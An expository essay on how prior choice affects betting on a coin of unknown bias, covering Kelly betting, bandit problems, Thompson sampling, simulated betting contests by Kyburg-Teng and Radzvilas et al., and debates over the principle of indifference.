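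The difference comes from the extreme credences. A bettor with a Beta(100,1) prior puts 99% of their wealth on heads at the first toss, so a tail, which has a one in ten chance, would leave them with 2% of it. In the ticket market, the same mistake matters only at prices between 0.9 and 0.99, and costs at most 0.18 on average at any of them. Log loss gives much more weight to errors near 0 and 1. Simulations in *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) confirm the connection. They weight the extra cost of fixed-price decisions at each price c by 1/(c(1−c)), and the total matches the shortfall in a Kelly bettor's growth to four decimal places.

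A Kelly bettor who doesn't know the chance can limit the danger of a wrong prior by starting with a small prior size. *Coin Betting and Parameter-Free Online Learning* (2016) describes a strategy that estimates the chance from earlier tosses and pulls the estimate slightly towards 1/2. This gives the same credence as the Jeffreys prior. After ten heads in a row, the strategy would turn $1 into $180.

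### When only buyers see the toss

So far the bettor has seen every toss, whichever side they took, so each result corrected their credence a little. A wrong prior can do lasting damage when people learn the outcome only if they take part. A diner learns nothing about a restaurant they avoid, and a doctor learns little about a treatment nobody prescribes.

Suppose the ticket always costs 0.5, the bettor can only buy or decline, and only buyers see how the coin lands. A short-sighted bettor considers only the next ticket and buys when their credence in heads is at least 0.5. With a Beta(1,3) prior, that credence is 0.25, so they decline. They see no toss, so their credence stays the same and they decline every later ticket. If the chance of heads is 0.9, they miss an average profit of 0.4 each time. The results about washing out don't help this bettor, because they concern what happens as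 data accumulate, and the bettor never collects any.

If the prior instead overstates the chance, the bettor keeps buying and the results correct the error. Suppose the chance is 0.1 and the bettor starts from Beta(3,1). They stop buying once tails outnumber heads by three, which takes 3.75 tosses and costs 1.5 in total, on average. With Beta(100,1), they stop only when tails lead by 100, at an average cost of about 50.

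The flat prior doesn't fully solve the problem. A short-sighted bettor who holds it buys the first ticket, but stops for good as soon as tails outnumber heads. If the chance of heads is 0.9, this happens with probability 1/9, usually because the first toss is a tail. If the chance is 0.6, it happens with probability 2/3, even though every ticket is a good buy.

*Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) studies the same trap among customers who choose between two products. Each customer sees all the earlier reviews and picks the product that looks better. One theorem assumes that the customers' prior is correct, meaning that the products' true success rates are drawn from it. If the first product has the higher prior mean, the probability that nobody ever tries the second is at least the difference between the two means. With priors of Beta(2,1) and Beta(1,2),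 that probability is at least one in three.

The proof uses the expected difference between the two products, updated as reviews come in. For someone with a correct prior, reviews can move this difference up or down, but its average stays at the initial gap of 1/3. A customer tries the second product only when the difference has fallen to zero or below. Since the difference can never exceed 1, there must be a probability of at least 1/3 that it never falls that far, because otherwise its average would be below 1/3.

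Banihashem and colleagues also show that short-sighted customers can settle on the worse product when they have independent Beta priors unrelated to the true success rates. For priors of fixed size, including flat ones, the probability of this does not fall to zero as the number of customers grows. Total losses therefore grow in proportion to the number of customers, whereas under good learning algorithms they grow roughly with the logarithm of that number. A small share of optimists, who judge each product by the highest success rate they find plausible, can reduce these losses considerably because they keep trying the better product until the evidence persuades everyone else.

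### What exploring is worth

A bettor who looks further ahead may buy a ticket at a small expected loss because the result could reveal a profitable series of bets. Statisticians call such problems *bandit problems*, after the "one-armed bandit" slot machines. Chakravorty and Mahajan (2014), in *Multi-Armed Bandits, Gittins Index, and Its Calculation*, describe the tension between choosing what looks best now and choosing what might prove best later. If future rewards are discounted at a constant rate and each option stays unchanged until someone tries it, the best policy is always to take the option with the highest *Gittins index*, a number calculated for each option.

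The ticket's index is the highest constant price at which a forward-looking bettor who can stop at any time would start buying. *Computing Optimal Sequential Allocation Rules In Clinical Trials* (Katehakis and Derman, 1985) calculates it for Beta priors. The discount factor can represent the probability that the game continues after each round, so with a factor of 0.9 the game lasts ten rounds on average. The following are some of the paper's results, rescaled to a price per ticket.

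| Prior | Credence in heads | Highest price, discount 0.5 | Highest price, discount 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1,1) | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Beta(10,10) | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Beta(100,100) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Beta(1,2) | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| Beta(1,3) | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.38 |

Exploring is worth most to people with small priors, because a few tosses can change their minds. With a discount factor of 0.9, the holder of Beta(1,1) would pay 0.20 more than their credence, while the holder of Beta(100,100) would pay almost nothing extra. At a price of 0.5, the holder of Beta(1,2) is about indifferent between buying and declining, but the holder of Beta(1,3) declines and never finds out that the chance is 0.9.

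A more patient bettor would decide differently. Under Beta(1,3), the probability that the chance exceeds 0.5 is 1/8. If the bettor expects the game to last long enough, they can afford a fixed number of trial purchases for that 1/8 probability of a long run of profits. Whether the bettor keeps declining to buy therefore depends on both their prior and their time horizon.

### Thompson sampling with a poor prior

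*Thompson sampling* is a simpler way to explore. In each round, the bettor chooses each option with the probability that it is the best one, given their current beliefs. With a Beta(1,3) prior and a price of 0.5, they buy with probability 1/8, so they wait eight rounds on average for their first ticket. If the coin then lands heads, the probability of buying in the next round rises to 5/16.

How well this works still depends on the prior. In *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling*, Liu and Li (2015) study this effect in a problem with two actions and two hypotheses about their rewards. Let w be the prior probability of the true hypothesis. *Regret* is the expected reward lost by not always choosing the better action. In the worst case, regret over T rounds grows in proportion to √(T/w) when w is small, and to √((1−w)T) when w is close to 1. They prove upper and lower bounds of this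 form, although the upper bounds assume that no single observation can favor one hypothesis over the other too strongly.

By these formulas, reducing w from 0.1 to 0.001 multiplies the worst-case regret by ten, and raising w from 0.99 to 0.9999 divides it by ten. In simulations of 10,000 rounds, averaged over 2,000 runs, regret followed the predicted pattern closely for very small and very large w. The pattern was similar with five hypotheses, a case the upper bounds don't cover.

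The example behind the lower bound for small w closely resembles the ticket at 0.5. One action succeeds half the time under both hypotheses. The other succeeds slightly more than half the time under the true hypothesis and slightly less under the false one. Someone who mostly believes the false hypothesis usually chooses the first action, which gives no evidence about which hypothesis is true. If w is 0.001, they at first try the informative action only about once in a thousand rounds.

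Later work confirms that a poor prior can matter, though changing a prior's shape does less harm than giving the best action almost no chance of being best. *Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data* (2025) notes that the method explores too little when the prior makes that chance too small, and that in the worst case the average regret per round may never vanish. *Thompson Sampling Algorithm for Stochastic Games* (2026) reports simulations with Gaussian, t, exponential and Beta priors in which regret varied more at first under some priors, but its long-run growth was the same under all four.

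The bounds from Liu and Li also don't carry over directly to Beta priors. Their analysis treats the hypotheses as unrelated, whereas a toss that supports a chance of 0.9 also supports 0.89 and 0.91. As they point out, a uniform prior over many hypotheses gives the true one very little probability, but Thompson sampling can still perform well when the hypotheses are related in this way. The decision to buy a ticket depends on the total probability of all the chances that would make it worth buying. For a ticket priced at 0.5, this total is 1/8 under Beta(1,3) but 2⁻¹⁰⁰ under Beta(1,100), so a Thompson sampler who starts with Beta(1,100) will in practice never buy one.

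## What have simulated betting contests shown?

Kyburg and Teng designed the ticket market as a contest between different ways of reasoning about an unknown chance. They argued that every sensible method ends up close to the observed frequency, so any difference in performance has to appear in the first few dozen tosses. For a bettor with a Beta prior, the formulas in the last section give the expected profit without a simulation. The contests are still worth examining because they include methods with no such simple formula, and because the researchers who ran them drew conclusions about the flat prior from the results.

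### A bettor who can wait

Kyburg and Teng programmed three bettors. One was a Bayesian that started from a Beta prior, usually the flat one. Another used the observed frequency as its credence. The third used a *confidence interval* instead of a single credence. This is a range produced by a method that captures the true chance in at least a stated share of cases, such as 90%. The third bettor bought tickets priced below the interval, sold tickets priced above it, and declined to bet at prices inside it. Its interval ran from 0 to 1 before the first toss, so it did not bet at first.

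The coins' chances of heads were 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and the runs lasted between 3 and 50 tosses. Kyburg and Teng ran each combination of settings 100 times. Because the confidence-interval bettor would skip many tosses, they gave every bettor a limited number of bets and divided the profit by that number, even if the bettor didn't use them all. The Bayesian and the frequency bettor saved their bets for the last tosses of each run, when they had the most data.

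These are the average profits over the five chances when bettors could bet on half the tosses and the intervals had 90% confidence.

| Tosses in the run | Observed frequency | Flat prior | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.208 | 0.292 | 0.067 |
| 10 | 0.304 | 0.315 | 0.289 |
| 20 | 0.320 | 0.319 | 0.393 |
| 50 | 0.329 | 0.330 | 0.444 |

In the shortest runs the flat prior did much better than the raw frequency, because its two imaginary tosses kept one or two real ones from moving the estimate too far. That advantage had disappeared by 20 tosses. The result in the last column is more surprising. Kyburg and Teng concluded that confidence methods can have a practical advantage over Bayesian ones, which would be a reason to do without a prior.

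### Luck or better prices?

Random error is unlikely to explain the result for the runs of 50 tosses, although Radzvilas, Peden and De Pretis (2021) suggest in *A Battle in the Statistics Wars* that it easily could, because each setting had only 100 runs. Each average in the bottom row of the table covers up to 12,500 bets, from 100 runs at each of five chances with 25 bets in each run. The profit on a single bet has a standard deviation of about 0.47, so the standard error of the difference between two such averages is about 0.006. The actual difference was 0.114, about nineteen times the standard error. Random error is a better explanation for some of the smaller gaps, such as the one between the 0.265 and 0.254 that the two bettors earned from a fair coin in runs of 20.

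The choice of prices explains the large gap much better. A bettor on the right side of a ticket gains |p−t| on average, so prices furthest from the chance are the most valuable. If the coin is fair, buying at 0.45 gains 0.05 on average and buying at 0.05 gains 0.45. Someone who bets at every price earns at most 0.25 per bet, while someone who declines all prices between 0.3 and 0.7 earns 0.35 per bet without knowing anything more about the coin.

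Averaged over the five chances, a bettor who doesn't choose among prices can expect to earn at most 0.33. The flat-prior Bayesian had effectively reached that limit by 50 tosses, so a better estimate of the chance could not have raised its profit to 0.444. A bettor who knew the chance and bet only at the more favorable half of the prices would average about 0.52. The confidence-interval bettor earned part of that extra profit because its rule for handling uncertainty also happened to reject the least profitable prices. A Bayesian could do the same deliberately by betting only when the price is far from their credence.

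If this explanation is right, the advantage should shrink as the limit on bets loosens. Kyburg and Teng varied the limit in runs of 20 tosses and also reported the average total profit per run.

| Bets allowed | Flat prior, per allowed bet | Confidence interval, per allowed bet | Flat prior, total | Confidence interval, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.312 | 0.534 | 0.62 | 1.07 |
| 6 | 0.325 | 0.480 | 1.95 | 2.88 |
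| 10 | 0.319 | 0.393 | 3.19 | 3.93 |
| 14 | 0.314 | 0.296 | 4.40 | 4.14 |
| 20 | 0.304 | 0.207 | 6.08 | 4.14 |

When bettors could bet on all 20 tosses, the order reversed. The confidence-interval bettor's total stopped growing at 4.14, which means it almost never found a fifteenth price it was willing to bet at. The Bayesian kept collecting small expected profits from the tosses the other bettor declined. Its average of 0.304 is close to the formulas' prediction of 0.308 for a bettor who starts from the flat prior and bets on each of the first 20 tosses.

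Kyburg and Teng recognized part of this problem. They wrote that the set-up might account for some of the difference and called for further work with a more refined Bayesian strategy. Their results for other confidence levels fit the same explanation. With ten bets in 20 tosses, the confidence-interval bettor averaged 0.413 at 70% confidence but 0.321 at 99%, because wider intervals exclude more prices and leave more of the allowed bets unused.

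### Four priors and five coins

Kyburg and Teng also tried other Beta priors, setting their size according to the length of the run. Their published comparison uses runs of 20 tosses, with bets on the last 10.

| Chance of heads | Beta(1,1) | Beta(11,1) | Beta(1,11) | Beta(11,11) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.394 | 0.248 | 0.410 | 0.342 |
| 0.3 | 0.291 | 0.214 | 0.303 | 0.293 |
| 0.5 | 0.254 | 0.204 | 0.220 | 0.254 |
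| 0.7 | 0.253 | 0.247 | 0.211 | 0.265 |
| 0.9 | 0.402 | 0.406 | 0.266 | 0.361 |
| All five | 0.319 | 0.264 | 0.282 | 0.303 |

Beta(1,11) has a mean of 0.083 and Beta(11,1) a mean of 0.917, so each prior's mean is close to the true chance at one end of the range. At a chance of 0.1, Beta(1,11) earned 0.016 more per bet than the flat prior, and Beta(11,1) earned 0.146 less. At 0.9, Beta(11,1) earned 0.004 more than the flat prior, and Beta(1,11) earned 0.135 less. The formulas predict a gain of about 0.006 and a loss of about 0.136, so the losses are almost exactly as predicted, while luck accounts for much of the variation in the gains. By symmetry, the flat prior should earn the same at 0.3 as at 0.7, but it earned 0.291 at 0.3 and 0.253 at 0.7, which shows how much luck remains in 100 runs.

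Kyburg and Teng concluded that a matching prior gains much less than a mismatched prior loses, which the formulas confirm. They also concluded that the flat prior's first place in the bottom row supports the principle of indifference, in the sense that people should not assume a biased prior without good reason.

The second conclusion depends on which coins the experimenters chose. The bottom row gives equal weight to five chances spread evenly between 0 and 1, which is very nearly what the flat prior assumes. For priors with a mean of 0.5, the size that minimizes the average loss over a set of coins is the average of p(1−p) divided by the average of (0.5−p)². For these five coins it is 0.17/0.08, or about 2.1. The flat prior has a size of 2, so it was almost certain to win among these priors.

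The winner depends on which coins are used. At chances of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, Beta(11,11) earned slightly more than the flat prior each time, though by the formulas the two are about level on average. The flat prior's lead over Beta(11,11) in the bottom row comes entirely from the coins with chances of 0.1 and 0.9. If all the coins had chances between 0.4 and 0.6, Beta(11,11) would be the better choice. The bottom row supports the flat prior only for someone who already thinks extreme chances are about as likely as moderate ones.

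### A larger contest

Radzvilas and colleagues repeated the contest on a much larger scale. They used the same five chances, with 1,000 runs at each and 1,000 bets in each run. Before each bet, the bettors saw nine new tosses and then bet on the tenth. In a second version, they saw four and bet on the fifth. The bettors kept all their earlier observations within a run, and all faced the same tosses and prices. There was no limit on the number of bets.

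The Bayesian started with a Beta(1,1), Beta(100,1) or Beta(1,100) prior, and there were nine new tosses before each bet. These are the average profits per bet after the first ten bets.

| Chance of heads | Beta(100,1) | Beta(1,1) | Beta(1,100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.024 | 0.406 | 0.405 |
| 0.3 | 0.057 | 0.291 | 0.252 |
| 0.5 | 0.134 | 0.253 | 0.139 |
| 0.7 | 0.254 | 0.283 | 0.061 |
| 0.9 | 0.410 | 0.410 | 0.040 |

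The 95% margins of error are between 0.008 and 0.011. The flat prior earned close to the best attainable average at every chance tested. Each biased prior did about as well when the coin was strongly biased in the same direction, but much worse in most other cases. In the version with four new tosses, when the chance was 0.1, Beta(100,1) lost 0.116 per bet over the first ten bets, while the flat prior gained 0.401.

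Radzvilas and colleagues conclude that a biased prior risked very bad results without any identifiable benefit. They attribute the flat prior's success to how quickly it responds to data, not to its symmetry between heads and tails. They expect that Beta(100,100), which is equally symmetric, would do worse with a biased coin. They did not simulate that case, but the formulas support their prediction. At a chance of 0.9, Beta(100,100) would average about 0.31 over the first ten bets, compared with 0.41 for the flat prior. With a fair coin, Beta(100,100) would be ahead by only 0.006.

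They also note that good results for the flat prior are compatible with both objective and subjective Bayesianism. On some versions of objective Bayesianism, a reasoner with no relevant evidence must use a flat prior. Subjective Bayesians think that such a reasoner may use one, and most of them probably would in this game.

### How slow was the recovery?

After 1,000 bets on a coin with a chance of 0.1, the holder of Beta(100,1) still had a lower average (0.402) than the holder of the flat prior (0.410). Radzvilas and colleagues take this as a sign that the bettor was still performing badly after thousands of tosses. But these averages cover all the bets so far, including the early losses. Multiplying the difference by the number of bets gives the total shortfall.

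| Bets so far | Tosses so far | Average, flat prior | Average, Beta(100,1) | Total shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 0.406 | 0.024 | 3.8 |
| 25 | 250 | 0.408 | 0.190 | 5.5 |
| 50 | 500 | 0.409 | 0.283 | 6.3 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 0.410 | 0.341 | 7.0 |
| 250 | 2,500 | 0.410 | 0.381 | 7.3 |
| 500 | 5,000 | 0.410 | 0.395 | 7.4 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.410 | 0.402 | 7.4 |

About half of the loss came in the first ten bets, and almost none came after the 250th. From then on the two bettors made nearly the same decisions, and the average of the one who started badly rose only because more good bets diluted the early losses. That recovery was slow, taking 1,000 or 2,000 tosses, but the lasting loss was fixed at what a well-informed bettor would earn in about 18 bets.

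The total is also much smaller than the 73 that a bettor with the same prior would lose over 1,000 bets at this chance by betting on every toss. Here the bettor saw nine tosses between bets, so the prior's influence faded after fewer bets.

### Did the biased priors bring no benefit?

The contest was poorly suited to finding a benefit from an informed prior, partly because none of the biased priors matched any of the coins. Their means of 0.99 and 0.01 each missed the nearest chance by 0.09. A prior of this size nearly ties with the flat prior at that distance, as the last section showed. The near ties at 0.1 and 0.9 were therefore to be expected, and are little evidence of what a well-chosen informed prior could earn.

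Even a perfect prior could have done only slightly better than the flat one. The flat-prior bettor had seen nine tosses before the first bet, which cut its expected loss per bet from 0.16 to 0.012 when the chance was 0.9. Over the first ten bets, a bettor who knew the chance was 0.9 would have beaten the flat-prior bettor by about 0.003 per bet. That is the largest advantage any prior could have, and the reported margin of error on each average was about 0.008, so the published comparison could not have detected it.

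The same data allowed a more precise comparison. All the bettors faced the same tosses and prices, so two of them earned different amounts only when a price fell between their credences. Most of the luck in their average profits was therefore shared, and subtracting one bettor's profit from the other's in each run would have removed it. With nine new tosses per bet, the margin of error on the difference between a bettor with the flat prior and one who knew the chance would have been roughly 0.0025. With four, the expected advantage would have been 0.007 and the margin about 0.003, so the contest could have detected the advantage clearly.

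There is already some sign of this precision in the published averages. The table below compares each biased prior with the flat prior, again after ten bets, at the chance nearest to the biased prior's mean.

| New tosses before each bet | Beta(1,100) at 0.1 | Beta(100,1) at 0.9 | Predicted by the formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine | −0.0008 | −0.0007 | −0.0009 |
| Four | +0.0026 | +0.0022 | +0.0015 |

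With four new tosses per bet, both biased priors did slightly better than the flat prior, as predicted. The differences are too small to matter to a bettor or to distinguish from zero using separate margins of error. But in all four cases they have the predicted sign and are within about 0.001 of the predicted size.

The benefit would have been easy to see if the bettors had bet from the first toss. At a chance of 0.9, Beta(100,1) would have earned 0.037 more per bet than the flat prior over the first ten tosses, several times the margin of error. But at a chance of 0.1, it would have lost 0.69 more per bet over the same ten tosses. If only these two chances were possible, a bettor would have to be about 95% sure that the chance was 0.9 before choosing Beta(100,1) for those ten bets.

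So Radzvilas and colleagues are right about the risk and about the general imbalance between gains and losses. Their stronger claim, that the biased priors had no identifiable benefit, holds for the priors and betting schedule they chose, but that is no reason to expect the same of an informed prior used from the first toss.

### A misprint in the payoffs

The payoffs given in the text of the 2021 paper can't be the ones that produced its results. According to the text, a bet on heads wins t if the coin lands heads and loses t if it lands tails, and a bet on tails wins or loses 1−t. With a fair coin, both bets would have an expected profit of zero at every price, so every bettor would break even on average, but the paper reports averages of about 0.25 for the flat prior.

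Radzvilas, Peden and De Pretis (2023), in *Making decisions with evidential probability and objective Bayesian calibration inductive logics*, describe the same kind of game with the usual ticket payoffs. The 2021 results are in line with the best averages attainable under those payoffs, so the simulations seem to have used the correct payoffs and the mistake is probably only in the printed rules. Anyone who tried to reproduce the contest from those rules would get quite different numbers.

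### Other bettors and later contests

The 2021 contest included three bettors who did not use a Beta prior. One used the observed frequency as its credence. It earned 0.407 at a chance of 0.1 and 0.251 with a fair coin after ten bets, almost the same as the flat prior. This is unsurprising, because the two credences are close after nine or more tosses.

Another bettor used confidence intervals, as in the 1999 contest. When its interval left more than one option open, it chose among them at random, and not betting could be one of them. With 50% intervals it roughly matched the flat prior. With 99% intervals it earned less, for instance 0.372 at a chance of 0.1, because it took longer to act on the evidence. Unlike Kyburg and Teng, Radzvilas and colleagues found no setting in which this bettor detectably beat the flat-prior Bayesian. But they had removed the limit on bets, which also removed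 the reward for waiting for a better price. Their result is therefore compatible with the earlier one and doesn't show that it was due to chance.

The last bettor followed an approach that the philosopher Jon Williamson defends partly because it protects against the worst possible losses. It computed a confidence interval and adopted the credence in that interval closest to 1/2. With 50% intervals, this bettor too earned about as much as the flat-prior Bayesian. With 99% intervals, it did well on the fair coin but averaged only 0.359 when the chance was 0.1, because its credence stayed too close to 1/2 for too long.

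The 2023 contest compared several rules for making decisions with intervals, in games with four new tosses before each bet. Its only Bayesian had a flat prior, so the contest adds no evidence about how much worse a bettor does with a biased one. The best interval-based bettors did as well as the Bayesian, but interval-based bettors that abstained more often generally did worse. Abstaining helped in the 1999 contest because bettors had a limited number of bets and could save one for a better price. Without a limit, a bettor who abstains gives up the expected profit from that toss.

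Neither contest seems to have been independently replicated. The nearest thing is a simulation on Metzger's personal blog. *Simulating a Statistics Head-to-Head Rumble* uses different rules, under which bettors state their own prices and a bookmaker decides which bets to accept. Of fourteen bettors, the one who knew the chance won all thirteen of its contests, and the one with an extreme subjective prior lost all thirteen, including the contest against a bettor labeled "Random". A wrong prior does worse against a bookmaker who can choose bets than in a market with random prices, because the bookmaker can pick out the bettor's mistakes. The result points the same way as the others, but an informal simulation with such different rules can't confirm their numbers.

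The same three researchers later studied reasoners who hold a set of priors instead of one. Radzvilas, Peden and De Pretis (2024) report in *The Ambiguity Dilemma for Imprecise Bayesians* that these reasoners performed worse than a standard Bayesian in a similar contest.

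## Does the principle of indifference single out the flat prior?

The flat prior won the 1999 contest largely because Kyburg and Teng spread their coins' chances evenly between 0 and 1. The principle of indifference, applied to the possible chances, would give a reason to hold the flat prior no matter which coins anyone chose.

### The case for equal treatment

Huemer (2009), in *Explanationist Aid for the Theory of Inductive Logic*, briefly defends the principle. Suppose a credence measures how much reason someone has to believe a claim. Someone with no reason to prefer either of two claims has equal reason to believe each, so their credences in the two should be equal. Huemer thinks this is close to true by definition, provided that reasons come in amounts.

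Laplace built the principle of indifference into his definition of probability. He defined probability as the number of favorable cases divided by the number of equally possible ones, and he called cases equally possible when we are equally uncertain of them. In 1774 he treated each possible chance as a possible cause of the observed results and gave them all equal probability beforehand. The textbook section *Reference prior for the binomial likelihood* calls this assumption Bayes's postulate, to distinguish it from Bayes's theorem.

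Thomas Bayes had reached the same prior earlier and defended it differently. In *An Essay towards solving a problem in the Doctrine of Chances* (1763), he imagines a level square table on which a ball is equally likely to stop anywhere. Someone throws one ball and draws a line through the place where it stops, then throws another ball n times and counts a success whenever it stops on a chosen side of the line. The position of the line fixes the chance of success, and every position is equally probable, so the flat prior is correct for this table.

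Bayes proves that every number of successes from 0 to n then has the same probability, 1/(n+1). This is because the n+1 resting places, including the one that fixed the line, are independent random points with the same distribution. The point that fixed the line is therefore equally likely to be nearest the chosen side, second nearest, and so on, and its rank determines the number of successes.

In a *scholium*, or explanatory note, Bayes argues that if we know nothing about an event, we have no reason to think it should "rather happen any one possible number of times than another". The same is true of the table before the first throw, so he concludes that the same rule applies to both. Richard Price, who sent the essay to the Royal Society after Bayes's death, reports that Bayes had at first assumed that equal intervals of chance are equally probable. Bayes moved to the argument about counts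 because he thought some readers might not accept that assumption.

If all n+1 possible numbers of heads in n tosses are equally probable for every n, the prior must be flat. The probability of n heads in n tosses is the average of pⁿ over the prior, so this average must be 1/(n+1) for every n. The flat prior has these averages, and they determine a distribution between 0 and 1 uniquely.

The words "for every n" are needed. Someone who is sure that the chance is either 0.211 or 0.789, and thinks the two equally likely, also gives every count the same probability in one, two or three tosses, but not in four. Among Beta priors, however, only Beta(1,1) gives equal probabilities to the three possible counts in two tosses.

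### Flat over which quantity?

Let r be the chance that two tosses in a row both land heads. Like p, r lies between 0 and 1, and someone who knows nothing about p also knows nothing about r. Suppose they spread their belief evenly over r instead of p. Since r = p², the probability that p is below some value x equals the probability that r is below x², which is x². The density of p is therefore 2p, which is Beta(2,1). Their credence in heads on the first toss is then 2/3, although they have no evidence that the coin favors heads.

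More generally, a flat prior on the chance of k heads in a row gives a Beta(k,1) prior on the chance of heads. So Beta(100,1), the badly biased prior of the earlier examples, is flat over the chance of a hundred heads in a row.

| Quantity over which belief is even | Prior on the chance of heads | Credence in heads before any toss | After one head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of heads | Beta(1,1) | 0.500 | 0.667 |
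| Chance of two heads in a row | Beta(2,1) | 0.667 | 0.750 |
| Chance of two tails in a row | Beta(1,2) | 0.333 | 0.500 |
| Chance of 100 heads in a row | Beta(100,1) | 0.990 | 0.990 |
| Chance that a matching pair is two heads | Symmetric, not a Beta | 0.500 | 0.571 |

For the last row, suppose someone tosses the coin twice and ignores the pair unless both tosses match. The chance that a matching pair is two heads is p²/(p²+(1−p)²). A flat prior on this chance treats heads and tails alike, but it gives a prior for p that peaks at 1/2 and falls to zero at 0 and 1.

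Ronald Fisher objected to the flat prior on these grounds in 1922, as Aldrich (2008) recounts in *R. A. Fisher on Bayes and Bayes' Theorem*. The difficulty is older and more general. In 1889 Joseph Bertrand asked how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle. The answer is 1/2, 1/3 or 1/4, depending on what one takes to be evenly distributed. In an example from Bas van Fraassen, which Schwarz discusses in *Simplicity and indifference*, a factory makes cubes with sides of up to 2 cm. The probability that the next cube's side is shorter than 1 cm is 1/2 if belief is spread evenly over lengths, and 1/8 if it is spread evenly over volumes.

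### Saving the principle without the prior

Some recent defenders of the principle deny that such cases refute it. Roger White, the best known of them, argues that the evidence can't be symmetric in both of the ways the objection assumes (discussed in Novack 2010, *A Defense of the Principle of Indifference*).

His argument also applies to the coin. Suppose that the evidence favors neither "p is below 1/2" nor "p is above 1/2", and that it also favors neither "r is below 1/4" nor "r is between 1/4 and 1/2". "p is below 1/2" and "r is below 1/4" are equivalent, so if evidential symmetry is transitive, the evidence must also favor neither "r is between 1/4 and 1/2" nor "p is above 1/2". But r is between 1/4 and 1/2 only when p is between 1/2 and about 0.71, and a person has more reason to believe that p is above 1/2 than that it is in this part of the range. White concludes that at least one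 of the original judgments of symmetry was mistaken. The principle applies only where the evidence is symmetric, so it never required both assignments.

Novack accepts the principle but finds this defense hard to accept, because a person who knows nothing relevant to either comparison seems to have no reason to treat either one as asymmetric. He instead rejects the assumption that if A is symmetric with B, and B with C, then A is symmetric with C. For example, a witness comparing color swatches with a getaway car may be unable to choose between any two neighboring swatches, yet see clearly that the first is a better match than the thousandth.

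Novack also denies that indifference has to mean equal degrees of belief. He thinks someone can, without making a mistake, suspend judgment about whether Bertrand Russell wore a blue sweater on his fortieth birthday and also about whether Russell wore a blue top of any kind, even though a blue sweater is only one kind of blue top.

Neither defense leads to Beta(1,1). White's argument shows that the evidence can't be symmetric over both p and r, but gives no reason for choosing p. Novack keeps both symmetries by dropping the requirement that beliefs obey the rules of probability, and without that requirement there need not be a prior at all. A defender of the flat prior still needs a reason to apply the principle to the chance of a single head.

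### Looking for a privileged quantity

The symmetry between heads and tails, the obvious candidate for such a reason, does not determine the prior size. If nothing distinguishes the two sides, swapping their names should not change the prior. This requirement rules out Beta(2,1), which favors heads, but every symmetric prior meets it, including the one in the last row of the table.

E. T. Jaynes, a physicist who defended objective priors, hoped to get more out of symmetry. He held that anything a problem leaves unspecified must make no difference to its answer. Bertrand's question leaves the circle's size and position unspecified, so the distribution of chords should be the same whatever they are. Jaynes showed that the only distribution meeting this condition gives the answer 1/2. In his sense, a problem is *well posed* if such conditions leave exactly one answer.

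Norton (2008), in *Ignorance and Indifference*, argues that this method fails when we know too little. He uses a mixture of water and wine in which the ratio of water to wine lies between 1/2 and 2, so the ratio of wine to water does too. An even spread over the ratio of water to wine gives a probability of 1/3 that there is more wine than water, while an even spread over the ratio of wine to water gives 2/3. The two descriptions are the same except that the names are swapped, so nothing in either could justify preferring it.

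For the mixture, other distributions respect the symmetry, such as one whose density is inversely proportional to the ratio, whichever ratio is used. But Norton shows that no distribution can respect all the symmetries of a quantity x about which we know only that it lies between 0 and 1. For example, we could replace x with 1−x or with 1−√(2x−x²). Each replacement reverses the order of the values, keeps them between 0 and 1, and undoes itself when applied twice.

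If relabeling makes no difference, the probability that x is below 0.5 must equal the probability that x is above the relabeled value of 0.5, which is 0.5 under one relabeling and about 0.134 under the other. So x is as likely to be above 0.5 as above 0.134, and the interval between them has probability zero. Repeating the argument from other starting points gives the whole range probability zero. According to Norton, Jaynes admitted in 1973 that problems like the wine and water one have too many symmetries for any solution to satisfy, but he left this out of his final book.

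This result is less damaging for a coin than for an arbitrary quantity between 0 and 1. Replacing p with 1−p amounts to exchanging heads and tails, which leaves the flat prior unchanged, whereas exchanging water and wine changes an even spread over their ratio. Replacing p with 1−√(2p−p²) corresponds to nothing anyone could do to a coin, so a bettor who knows that p is a chance can reasonably ignore that transformation. But this again leaves only the symmetry between heads and tails, which every symmetric prior satisfies. When Jaynes looked for a further invariance in 1968, he arrived at the Haldane prior, Beta(0,0), not the flat one.

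Bayes's argument about counts is a better reply to Fisher, because the number of heads in ten tosses is the same whether we describe the coin by p or by p². As Aldrich notes, A. W. F. Edwards and Stephen Stigler have both argued that the scholium escapes Fisher's objection for this reason. In two tosses, Beta(2,1) gives probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2 to zero, one and two heads, so anyone who insists on equal probabilities for the counts must reject it.

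However, the scholium's argument doesn't follow from the standard axioms of probability, as the biographical entry *Bayes, Thomas* points out. Fisher accepted Bayes's calculation for the table, where a physical process makes all positions equally probable, but he denied that knowing nothing about a coin amounts to knowing that such a process set its chance of heads. Someone who accepts the appeal to observable results may still ask why it should apply to the number of heads rather than to the order of heads and tails.

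### Sequences or counts

Two tosses can produce four sequences: HH, HT, TH and TT. A person with no evidence has no obvious reason to expect one more than another, so the principle seems to assign each a probability of 1/4. If the first toss lands heads, HH and HT remain and are equally probable, so the credence in heads on the second toss is still 1/2.

Longer sequences give the same result. If all sequences of n+1 tosses are equally probable, any record of the first n tosses has two equally probable continuations, so even after a hundred heads the credence that the next toss will land heads is still 1/2. Someone who applies the principle to sequences therefore has the same credences about the tosses as someone who is certain that the coin is fair, and can never learn from experience.

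If the principle applies to the number of heads, each of the three possible counts gets 1/3. HT and TH split the probability of one head equally, so each gets 1/6. The probability of a head on the first toss is 1/3 + 1/6 = 1/2, and the credence in another head after that is (1/3)/(1/2) = 2/3, which matches the rule of succession.

Whether the principle supports learning from experience depends on whether we apply it to sequences or to counts. Zabell (1989), in *The Rule of Succession*, suggests that Bayes may have worked on his problem in reply to David Hume, who had asked in 1748 what justifies such learning. A notebook shows that Bayes had some of his results between 1746 and 1749. Huemer lists Charles Peirce, Ludwig Wittgenstein and John Maynard Keynes among those who endorsed equal probabilities for sequences, which rule out learning from experience.

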